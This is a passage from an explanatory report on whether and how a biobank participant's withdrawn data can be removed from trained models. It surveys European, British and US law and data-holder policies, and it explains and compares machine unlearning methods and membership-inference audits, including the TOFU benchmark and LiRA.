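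The controller has to produce the evidence, and the EDPB wants to see who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the controller took effective measures, it may find that the controller has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Even good test results have limited value, because resistance to well-known attacks does not establish that the model would resist other attacks.

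The EDPB's test is whether anyone could get information about the participant out of the model, whereas the definition of unlearning counts any remaining influence of her data. A model trained on her scans could therefore be anonymous if their only remaining effect is a slight shift in parameters that half a million people's data helped to set. She would then have no claim under the GDPR to be removed from it. The EDPB accepts this result even when the original training was unlawful, as long as the controller can show that the model is now anonymous.

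If the model is not anonymous, a person's right to erasure can in principle extend to it, but the EDPB does not say how a provider should do this. It mentions unlearning as an extra safeguard that a controller relying on legitimate interests might offer. People could report that a model had memorised their data, and the controller would then assess which unlearning techniques might help. Elsewhere the EDPB mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", without saying whether suppression is enough.

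Regulators can also order a controller to delete a dataset or a whole model. The EDPB discusses such orders as a remedy for unlawful processing and says they must be proportionate. A regulator may consider how much personal data is involved and whether retraining would solve the problem. Training done before a withdrawal remains lawful under Article 7(3), so the withdrawal alone would not normally justify deleting a model. A regulator would have much stronger grounds if the provider ignored a valid erasure request and went on using a model that contained the person's data.

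France's regulator, the CNIL, gave more practical advice in 2025. It wants providers to consider retraining when someone makes a valid request that applies to the model itself, but accepts that retraining is sometimes disproportionate and that filtering the outputs can then be an alternative. It also accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing the request. The advice is realistic about what providers can do at present, but a participant who asked for removal could find that their data was filtered from the outputs and not removed from the model.

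The EDPB's opinion leaves out the stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes health and genetic data like UK Biobank's. It also does not bind the British regulator that supervises UK Biobank.

A court ruling has since made the answer depend more on who holds the data. According to Stanford Law School's summary of *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that data stripped of direct identifiers remains personal if re-identification is reasonably likely, given the means available to the particular recipient. By the same reasoning, a model might contain personal data when UK Biobank holds it, because UK Biobank can link its codes to names, but not when a university that can't make that link holds it. Stanford Law School doubts that the reasoning carries over so easily, since the court had a fixed dataset in mind and a model produces new inferences.

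### The changes under way in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to write a similar idea into the GDPR itself. Its proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A provider without the key to the biobank's codes could then have argued that the law did not cover its model.

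The member states rejected that amendment. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition.

The member states accepted a new article on AI, which could make the right to withdraw consent less useful. noyb's *AI* (2026), a critical commentary from an Austrian privacy campaign group, describes the article as a general permission to use personal data "in the context of AI" on the basis of legitimate interests, and calls this "digital expropriation". The member states added a reference to the right to object, but noyb points out that people would have that right anyway. White describes the article more mildly, as a clarification of the legal ground with safeguards. On either reading, AI developers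 would have less reason to ask for consent. People whose data they used without it would have no consent to withdraw and would have to object under Article 21. UK Biobank's participants would notice little difference, since it already relies on legitimate interests and comes under British law.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the camps there were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

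The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation on sharing health records, and most of its rules on reusing them for research apply from March 2029. People will be able to opt out of such reuse without giving a reason. Under Article 71, authorities may then no longer release their identifiable data under new permits, but permits issued before the opt-out remain valid. If a research group gets its permit in May and a patient opts out in June, the group can keep using her records until the permit expires. The opt-out would not require the group to remove her data from a model.

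### When American regulators delete models

In the United States, California has gone furthest in extending privacy law to models. According to Stanford Law School, a 2024 amendment expanded the state's definition of personal information to cover "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. This resembles the part of the EDPB's test about queries. Californians can ask a business to delete their personal information, and the business has 45 to 90 days to comply. Stanford Law School considers it unclear how this applies to a model's parameters, which hold learned patterns rather than separate records that could be deleted. The law would probably not help someone leaving a biobank, because it applies mainly to commercial businesses and exempts much medical research.

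The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but had kept them, and that it had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which it alleged had collected data from children without their parents' permission.

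Individuals can't obtain such an order, and the FTC uses them to punish misconduct. Still, Everalbum's broken promise was much like a broken promise of "no further use." A company that told customers it would stop using their data but kept profiting from a model trained on it would run some risk of a similar case.

### What data holders require

A biobank can impose duties on researchers that the law does not, because it decides who gets the data. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) requires research institutions to deal "promptly and appropriately" with any "no further use" withdrawal that UK Biobank tells them about. If they don't, UK Biobank can end the agreement immediately and require them to return or destroy the data it supplied. For details, the clause refers to the levels of withdrawal on UK Biobank's website, but it does not specify what would be appropriate for a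 trained model.

The ownership rules do little to settle whether a withdrawal reaches a trained model. Researchers own their results, and UK Biobank owns the data it supplied, including any that the results incorporate. UK Biobank might argue that a model incorporates its data if it has memorised whole records, but that would be hard to argue about the faint trace that most participants probably leave.

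UK Biobank's guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers who train a model on participant-level data (records of individual people) to keep its architecture, the model's design before training. They also own the parameters, but must return them to UK Biobank as derived variables, which other researchers can then use.

Researchers may also share the trained model directly, but they must first assess whether it could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent ones (including synthetic ones), or otherwise substitute for the data. UK Biobank treats sharing a model that could do any of these as giving direct access to participant-level data, which it forbids. It leaves this judgement to the researchers, who have an interest in concluding that their model is safe to share.

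Under this arrangement, when a participant withdraws, UK Biobank may still hold parameters that her data helped to set, and may be supplying them to other research groups. It promises to destroy all the information she provided, which does not literally include parameters. But UK Biobank accepts that a model that can reproduce individual records is equivalent to those records, so it would be hard to justify destroying her records while keeping such a model.

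UK Biobank requires researchers to delete downloaded data when their project ends, but its AI guidance doesn't require them to delete the models they trained on it. If a participant withdraws a year later, the researchers may still have the model but not the rest of its training data. They then couldn't retrain the model without the participant's data unless UK Biobank gave them access again.

Other data holders control the models more tightly. UK LLC, a British service that links data from long-running population studies, lets researchers use AI methods inside its secure computing environment. The policy that UK LLC (2026) published in May bars them from taking any model out. If a participant withdraws, UK LLC at least knows where to find every model trained on her data. The policy also prevents hospitals outside the environment from using the models, which is a considerable drawback. UK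 LLC says it will keep the policy under review.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases some human genomic data only to approved researchers. In a 2025 notice, it barred them from sharing generative models trained on this data with anyone outside the approved group, or keeping the models after the project closes. When a participant withdraws, however, NIH stops distributing her data but does not retrieve what it has already sent out for approved research.

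The published rules of UK Biobank and UK LLC don't say what should happen to a trained model after a "no further use" withdrawal. A provider deciding what to do with a model trained on the participant's data would have little guidance beyond the word "appropriately". UK Biobank's AI guidance and UK LLC's policy on models do not mention withdrawal, and UK Biobank's procedure for enforcing withdrawals on its research platform does not mention trained models.

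### Should a withdrawal reach into models?

If withdrawal never applied to trained models, a provider could avoid its effect by training early. When a participant withdrew, the provider could delete her records and still benefit from them through the model for years. Each prediction would depend on parameters fitted partly to her data, so a participant who had chosen "no further use" could fairly object that the use was continuing.

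The main counterargument is that unlearning can't deliver what people expect from it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024), which is mainly about generative AI, argues that removing training data's influence and suppressing outputs can't substitute for each other, and that neither controls what people do with the outputs they get. The paper therefore warns lawmakers against treating unlearning as a general way to comply with privacy law.

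Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, cite that paper as a reason to doubt that unlearning can ever fully deliver the right to be forgotten. They see more promise in other uses, such as removing mislabelled records to improve a model's accuracy. They also raise a question that closely resembles the biobank's. If a provider corrects a dataset that broke the rules of the EU's AI Act, must it also remove the effect of the bad data from models already trained on it? They think lawmakers or courts should settle this. If the answer is yes, unlearning might be a cheaper way to comply than retraining.

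Cooper and colleagues are right about the limits of removal, as the example of the participant's sister showed. But those limits are a better argument against relying on unlearning for confidentiality than against using it to honour a withdrawal. The participant asked for her own data to stop being used, and removing its influence would achieve that even if the model could still predict her diagnosis.

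Filters are a poor substitute for removal, especially once a model has been shared. The EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data by querying a model, without making it harder for someone with direct access to extract it. If UK Biobank has passed a model's parameters to other research groups, a filter on the original provider's system will not affect what those groups can extract.

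Shared parameters also make removal difficult. Stanford Law School notes that companies build products on top of one another's models, so unlearning a record in one model does not remove it from everything built on that model. It also warns that removing data can make predictions worse for some groups of patients. It concludes that absolute erasure is unlikely to work and that the solution probably lies in governing what AI systems remember.

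There is good reason not to promise absolute erasure, but a provider can still remove someone from the models it controls, just as UK Biobank removes participants from its own platform. UK Biobank could state in its contract which models a provider must retrain, apply unlearning to or delete after a withdrawal, and by when. If it decided that withdrawal does not apply to any models, it could tell participants before they join.

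## How can a person's data be taken out of a trained model?

A provider that accepts the participant's withdrawal can retrain the model without her data, which guarantees that the data has no remaining influence. Some methods that need less computation guarantee that any remaining influence would be hard to detect, and others guarantee nothing. Several of the better ones work only if the provider prepared for withdrawals before training the model.

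### Training again from the start

The provider can delete the participant's records and retrain the model from scratch on everyone else's. The new model has never been trained on the deleted records, so the unlearning is exact, and the method is easy to explain to a participant. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses full retraining as the baseline that any other method must improve on.

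Retraining takes far more computing for some models than for others. Retraining a model that reads chest X-rays and their reports took about 14 hours, according to *A new playbook for patient privacy in the age of foundation models* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters took three days on 512 high-end processors in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). But one retraining can cover every withdrawal since the last one. A provider that already retrains once a year to add new data could leave out the data of people who have withdrawn with almost no extra computing, though that data would stay in use until the next retraining.

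Retraining also requires the retain set, which a research group may no longer have. Any underlying model that learned from the participant's scans has to be retrained too.

### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to make exact unlearning cheaper. It works as follows:

1. The provider randomly divides the participants into groups called shards and trains a separate network on each. All of one person's records should go into the same shard.
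2. It divides each shard into slices. The network trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. Before adding each slice, the provider saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters at that moment.
3. To make a prediction, every network gives its answer and the most common answer wins.
4. When someone withdraws, the provider finds her slice, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice came in, and trains that one network onwards without her.

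The provider trained the checkpoint and the other networks without her data, so the resulting system has the same distribution as one trained entirely without it.

With 20 shards, the provider trains each network on 25,000 of the biobank's 500,000 participants, so one withdrawal means retraining one network, or 5% of the system. Dividing each shard into 50 slices reduces the average further. The provider repeats only about 4% of that network's training if the participant's data is in the last slice, but all of it if the data is in the first. On average, it repeats about two-thirds of the network's training, which is 3.4% of the training for the whole system.

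The savings disappear quickly when many people leave. Each withdrawal misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so fifty random withdrawals affect on average

20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5 shards

which is 92% of the system. Handling the fifty one at a time would be worse, because fifty retrainings at 5% each cost as much as training everything two and a half times. The 158 people who confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank by May 2026 would almost certainly have affected every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues put the useful limit at about three requests per shard, or 60 here.

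In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the right label was among the system's top five predictions 19 percentage points less often.

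Accuracy falls because each network sees too few examples of each category. If 500 participants in the biobank have a rare disease, each of the 20 networks trains on roughly 25 of them, and combining the networks' votes doesn't fully make up for that. Starting every network from a model trained on public images greatly reduces the accuracy loss. With ten shards, the loss fell to about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories.

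*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee holds only if people's decisions to leave do not depend on the published model. Someone who leaves after reading a news story meets this condition, but someone who leaves because she found that the model had memorised her scan does not, since her decision carries information about how the provider happened to divide the data. The paper's proposed remedy includes choosing each shard independently of the others.

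SISA suits a provider that trains medium-sized models and expects occasional withdrawals. If each of the 20 networks had 49.5 million parameters, like the hospital-record model of Stibbe and colleagues, a thousand checkpoints would take up about 200 gigabytes, which is practical to store. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider such schemes rarely practical for large language models because of the storage and specialised training they need. A provider that has already trained one big network on everyone's data can't use SISA without retraining from scratch.

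### Models with removable parts

Shi and colleagues apply the same principle to whole datasets. FlexOlmo is a 37-billion-parameter language model made of a public part and seven added modules, called experts, each trained on a different dataset such as news or mathematics. Each dataset's owner freezes a copy of the public model and trains only their own expert alongside it. A small component called the router assigns each piece of text to particular experts. The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, learned only from that expert's data.

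The provider removes a dataset by deleting its expert and its row in the router, with no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. They describe deletion as a guarantee of complete removal, which is right for the basic design. However, they offer an optional step that tunes all the router's rows together on public documents chosen to resemble each private dataset. After that step, the remaining rows depend slightly on the deleted dataset, so exact removal would also require repeating the tuning without it.

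Removing a whole expert removes too much when only one participant withdraws, and nobody can train 500,000 experts, one per person. A biobank could be one expert among several, and her withdrawal would then mean retraining only that expert. The design better suits a hospital that withdraws all its data at once, or data that its owners allow for some purposes and not others, since the provider can switch an expert off for particular users.

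Even when data is confined to a separate expert, the model can reproduce some of it while that expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and tried to make it reproduce the rest. They succeeded with 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them. For private data, they recommend training each expert with differential privacy.

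### Limiting each record's effect in advance

Training a model with differential privacy leaves less to remove if a person later withdraws consent. Each training step computes a gradient for every record, which gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on that record fastest and the rate of that increase. The step shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed cap, averages the gradients, and adds enough random noise to hide any one record's share. This procedure satisfies the two inequalities of (ε, δ)-unlearning, with the model trained on the person's data in place of the unlearned one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, conclude that the provider can leave the model unchanged after the person withdraws and still meet the definition.

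Bourtoule and colleagues don't count differentially private training as unlearning. They want a withdrawn record to have no effect on the model, which would require ε = 0, and a model trained with ε = 0 can't learn anything. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to every method that guarantees an ε above zero, including those that change the model after a withdrawal. In practice, the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how small ε is and whom it covers.

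A differential privacy guarantee usually covers one record, but a participant may have a dozen scans. The value of ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so ε = 0.5 per scan becomes ε = 6 for twelve scans, and a guarantee that weak is practically useless. The provider therefore has to cap each person's total contribution instead of each record's. The same scaling applies to groups, so a provider that wanted to promise ε = 1 for removing 158 people together would have to train with an ε of about 0.006 per person.

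Noise at that level greatly reduces accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of house numbers, with enough differential privacy to support ten removals at a total ε of about 0.1. It recognised 22.7% of the digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they used differential privacy only for the lower layers and a different removal method for the last one.

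### Correcting the parameters directly

That other method is the Newton step. In a simple model that has finished training, the gradients of all the records cancel out. If the provider takes one record away, the rest no longer cancel, and the Newton step estimates where the parameters have to move for them to cancel again:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained parameters and w⁻ is the corrected parameters. Δ is the gradient of the removed record's loss at w*, including that record's share of any penalty on large parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the gradient of the remaining records' loss varies as the parameters change.

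The formula can be applied to the five blood pressures. The trained parameter is their mean, 140, and the loss for each reading is the squared error. The gradient for the reading being removed, 190, is 2 × (140 − 190) = −100. Each of the other four readings contributes 2 to H, so H = 8. The corrected parameter is 140 − 100/8 = 127.5, which is exactly what retraining would give.

The step is exact here because the squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the curvature changes from place to place and the step lands slightly off target. The remaining records' gradients then don't quite cancel. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of what is left over is at most

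4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of records, C is a cap on any record's gradient, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The leftover shrinks as the dataset grows, so a biobank is a favourable setting.

However, even a tiny remaining effect on the model's parameters can reveal that the participant's data was used. Suppose she is the only person in the biobank with a certain genetic variant, and the model has one parameter for that variant. A model trained without her, with a penalty on large parameters, would set that parameter to exactly zero. If the Newton step leaves it at 0.0001, anyone who inspects it can tell that somebody with the variant was in the training data. Guo and colleagues use a similar example to show that closeness to the retrained model is not enough.

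The provider uses noise to hide any influence of the data that remains after the Newton step. Before training, it draws a random vector b and adds bᵀw to the loss, which shifts the final parameters by a random amount. If the noise is large compared with the remaining influence, an observer can't distinguish the two, and the removal satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) repeats the warning that the Newton step alone does not certify removal unless it is exact. Because the noise is added before training, a provider can't use this method to certify removal from a model trained without it.

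Each removal leaves some trace of the deleted data in the model. These traces add up, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the provider must retrain the model. In experiments on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections. Similarly, removing the data of a patient with an unusual disease would probably add more to the total than removing a typical patient's data.

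The proof requires a convex loss and a linear model, so it does not cover a whole neural network. The Hessian would also be far too large, with about 2.5 quadrillion entries for a network of 49.5 million parameters. Guo and colleagues avoid both problems by freezing a large network trained on public data and fitting only a final linear layer to the data that people might withdraw. The largest networks they used this way were ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on a billion Instagram images, and the language model RoBERTa. On a million photographs of scenes, supporting more than 10,000 removals from the final layer at ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining that layer.

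This design is practical for a biobank. A provider could take a network trained on public images, fit a linear layer to participants' scans, and then honour thousands of withdrawals in seconds each. The model might lose a few points of accuracy, and perhaps more if training on public photographs prepares it poorly for reading brain scans. The number of parameters in the final layer also matters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that when a model has many parameters relative to its data, one Newton step needs so much noise that it damages what the model should keep, while two successive steps need far less.

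### Proofs for whole neural networks

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) gives a guarantee that covers every layer. During training, the provider saves a checkpoint K steps before the end. When someone withdraws consent, the provider returns to that checkpoint, trains for K steps without her data, and adds noise to the final parameters. A provider that saved no checkpoint can reconstruct one by mathematically reversing the last K steps. Unlike the earlier checkpoint that SISA returns to, this one was already trained on her data, so the noise has to mask its remaining influence.

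The proof assumes a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient changes no faster than a known constant L, and a limit on the size of any record's gradient. It also assumes that every training step uses the entire dataset, while providers normally train large networks on small batches. The noise they have to add is proportional to the share of records removed and to

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K

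where T is the total number of steps, η is the step size, and m of the n records are leaving. When K = T, the provider is retraining from scratch and h is zero.

How much the provider gains by repeating only some of the training steps depends on ηL. With 1,000 training steps, ηL = 0.01 and only a few people leaving, repeating the last 500 steps reduces the required noise by less than 1% compared with repeating none. Repeating the last 900 reduces it by 37%, and repeating the last 990 reduces it by 91%. If ηL is 0.001 instead, repeating the last 500 reduces it by 38%. The formula allows for the worst case, in which a small early difference grows at every later step, so real models probably differ less than it assumes. But a provider that wants the certificate still has to add the noise the formula requires.

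Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumptions about the loss. In their method of model clipping, the provider starts from the trained model and repeats this update on the retain set:

x ← clip(x − η(g + λx)) + noise

Here x is the list of all the model's parameters and g is the gradient on a batch of retained records. The term λx pulls the parameters towards zero. "Clip" scales the list down if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a cap C. After clipping, a model that trained on the participant's data and one that didn't can be at most 2C apart, whatever happened earlier. Adding noise of a similar size then makes the two models hard to tell apart, and each repetition makes it harder.

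Their theorem gives the number of repetitions required. For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, it works out as follows:

| Noise on each parameter (standard deviation) | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| C | 21 |
| C/2 | 182 |
| C/4 | about 133,000 |

So the noise can't be much smaller than C. That is a lot of noise for a large network, because C limits the length of the entire parameter list, while the noise is added to every parameter separately. With 49.5 million parameters, even noise of C/4 on each adds up to a random change about 1,760 times as long as C. The provider can then repair the model by ordinary training on the retain set, which keeps the guarantee because it doesn't use her data. But the more damage the noise does, the closer the repair comes to full retraining. Koloskova and colleagues also have a variant that caps the gradients instead, which needs less noise per update as the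 number of updates grows.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reduces the noise by replacing the worst-case distance of 2C with an estimate of how far apart the two models are. One participant in 500,000 probably moves the model very little, so the reduction could be large. But the guarantee holds only if the estimate is right, and the provider would have to retrain at least once to measure the distance directly.

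A certificate of this kind does not mean that the model still works. Mu and Klabjan note that a provider could satisfy the definition perfectly by replacing every model with random parameters. Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and then given the same noisy updates, so the updates could damage both models equally.

Tests of these two methods are still far from the scale of a large medical model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) included both in experiments on CIFAR-100 and the text of Shakespeare. The experiments found no evidence against either guarantee, while several methods without a proof left much larger detectable traces.

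### Methods without a proof

Providers of large networks mostly have to choose among methods that come with no guarantee. These methods work on a model already trained in the ordinary way and take much less computation than retraining. In their formulas, p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for input x, and F and R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

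Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Training lowers the loss on each record, so the provider instead changes the parameters to raise it on the forget set:

maximise L_F = F[−log p(y|x)]

Raising the model's loss on the participant's records makes it less likely to give the answers in them. But the loss has no upper limit. Reducing an answer's probability from 1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 4.6, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by another 4.6, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the answer has become unlikely. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe how the resulting gradients can grow without limit and ruin the rest of the model.

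Even brief gradient ascent moves the model toward the wrong result. If the participant had high blood pressure and then a stroke, gradient ascent makes the model predict a lower probability of stroke for someone with her history, which a model retrained without her data would not do. A patient like her could then be falsely reassured.

The common remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time:

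minimise −L_F + λL_R

The second term, L_R, is the ordinary training loss on everyone else's records, weighted by λ. It trains the model to predict well on those records while the first term trains it to predict badly on hers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that this helps, but that the model still deteriorates over time because a fixed λ can't adjust when the balance between the two terms shifts.

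Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the forgetting term itself:

minimise (2/β) · F[log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)]

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β controls how quickly the method's push against the answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO moves the parameters exactly as gradient ascent would. With β = 1, the push has shrunk to 2% of its initial strength once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. With β close to zero, the push hardly shrinks and the method behaves almost like gradient ascent. Lizzo and Heck say that the model collapses much more slowly under NPO and that NPO better balances forgetting and usefulness. The push never quite reaches zero, and nothing in the formula makes it stop where the retrained model would be.

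Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network and ignores the answers. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The objective is

minimise F[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + α · R[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where h(x) is the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same for the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α weights the second term. For inputs from the forget set, the first term makes the layer produce the same meaningless numbers every time, so later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second term keeps the activations unchanged for everyone else's inputs. A retrained model would process the participant's scan like any other scan, so a model that responds to it with noise is behaving in a way that retraining would not produce.

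### A method for patients' scans and notes

Researchers developed most of these methods for text or ordinary photographs. Hardan and Taratynova of MBZUAI built Forget-MI for medical models that process an image together with its written report. Such a model converts the image and the report into separate lists of numbers and also combines them into a joint list, so it can retain information about a patient's scan, the report, or the connection between them.

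Forget-MI minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One pushes the separate image and text representations of patients who withdrew consent away from where the original model placed them, and another does the same to the representation that links image and text. The other two keep the corresponding representations in place for everyone else. The method also adds slight noise to the withdrawn patients' images and lightly edits their reports, so that the model forgets near-copies as well as the originals.

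The test data were 6,742 chest X-rays with reports from 1,663 patients, labelled by how much fluid had collected in the lungs. The researchers removed 3%, 6% or 10% of the data, taking out all of each chosen patient's X-rays so that none could still influence the model. On average, the success score of a membership inference attack fell by about 0.20. The model's accuracy on the removed patients also fell, by about 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On patients it had never seen, the model did about as well as the retrained model.

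MBZUAI counts the lower accuracy on removed patients as a success, but a drop below the retrained model's accuracy on the same patients would be damage rather than forgetting.

Forget-MI took about five hours, compared with 14 for retraining. At this size, saving nine hours is hardly worth giving up an exact guarantee, since a hospital could retrain over a weekend. The savings would matter more for a model that takes weeks to train, but the method may not work as well there. It also needs careful adjustment, because the best weights for the four losses changed with the share of data removed. The smallest share tested was 3%, or roughly 50 patients, which is far larger than the biobank participant's share of one in 500,000.

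### Two hundred invented authors

To compare such methods fairly, researchers need facts that a model could have learned only from the forget set. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, provides them. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers train a language model on all 4,000, then use the method being tested to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compare the result with a second model trained without those authors.

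TOFU's main score is forget quality. For each question about a removed author, researchers compute the probability a model assigns to several wrong answers relative to a reworded correct one. They do this for both the unlearned and the retrained model, then use a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether the two sets of results differ. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A score near 1 means the test detected almost no difference, and a score near 0 means it detected a clear one.

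Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, applied six methods to the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers. SPUL and ICUL leave the parameters alone and change only the prompt, which makes them forms of suppression. The forget quality scores were:

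| Method | 2 authors removed | 10 authors removed | 20 authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |

NPO and two related methods scored above 0.91 every time, and their general usefulness stayed roughly constant as the number of removed authors grew. The two prompt-based methods clearly failed once there were more authors to hide. These results are for plain questions, and Gupta and colleagues recovered much of the information by asking trickier ones.

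The scores for two authors are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only 40 questions. The test measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions. With 40 questions, a score of 0.919 corresponds to a gap of 5 questions, and RMU's 0.765 to a gap of 6. Even a gap of 12 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The results for 20 authors use 400 questions, so a high score there is considerably stronger evidence. A request from a single participant resembles the smallest test, where an auditor can learn the least from the score.

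Other scores on the same benchmark reward methods for forgetting too much, a weakness that Yoon and colleagues criticise. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use a score that combines general usefulness with two measures of how badly the model reproduces the correct answers about removed authors. Their method, BLADE, raises the model's uncertainty about each word of those answers only to a set level, which prevents the runaway damage of gradient ascent. On a model with about 1 billion parameters, BLADE scored at least 0.80 in all three tests.

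The retrained model scored 0.655 in the test with two authors. It still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166 by guessing. BLADE scored higher partly by making the model worse at guessing. A provider that chose its method by this score would prefer BLADE, even though only retraining, of the two, is certain to remove the data.

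## Can a membership test show that a record is gone?

Scores such as forget quality compare a model's answers across a whole set of questions. A participant who withdraws has a narrower question, which is whether anyone can still tell that the model trained on her records. An auditor can check this by running a membership inference test after the removal. Researchers call these tests attacks because someone could also use them to invade people's privacy. If the test still picks out her records, the removal failed, but a negative result is much harder to interpret.

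### Starting from the loss

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest test guesses that any record with a loss below some threshold was a member, meaning that the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tried this test on a network trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The test was right about 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members.

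The test could reliably show that some photographs were not in the training data, but not that any photograph was. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members, it was always right.

Some records are easy for any model to predict, even one that never trained on them. A medical model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 99% for a textbook case it has never seen, and 70% for an odd case it trained on. A membership test that applies the same probability threshold to both cases will misclassify at least one of them.

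### Comparing models with and without her

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works out what to expect for each record separately:

1. The auditor trains many models of the same design, called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the participant's record and half do not.
2. Each shadow model gives some probability p to the correct answer for her record. The auditor converts it to a score, log(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve and the raw probabilities do not.
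3. The auditor fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on her record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The auditor computes the same score s for the model under audit and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large ratio is evidence that the model trained on her record. The auditor flags the model if the ratio exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer false positives. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of this score detects more members at the same false positive rate, provided the two fitted distributions are correct.

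Suppose the participant has had a stroke. Models that trained on her scan give the answer "stroke" an average score of 2 (a probability of 88%), and models that did not train on it give an average of 1 (73%). Scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under audit gives a probability of 90%, its score is 2.2, which is about 16 times as likely for a model that trained on her scan as for one that did not.

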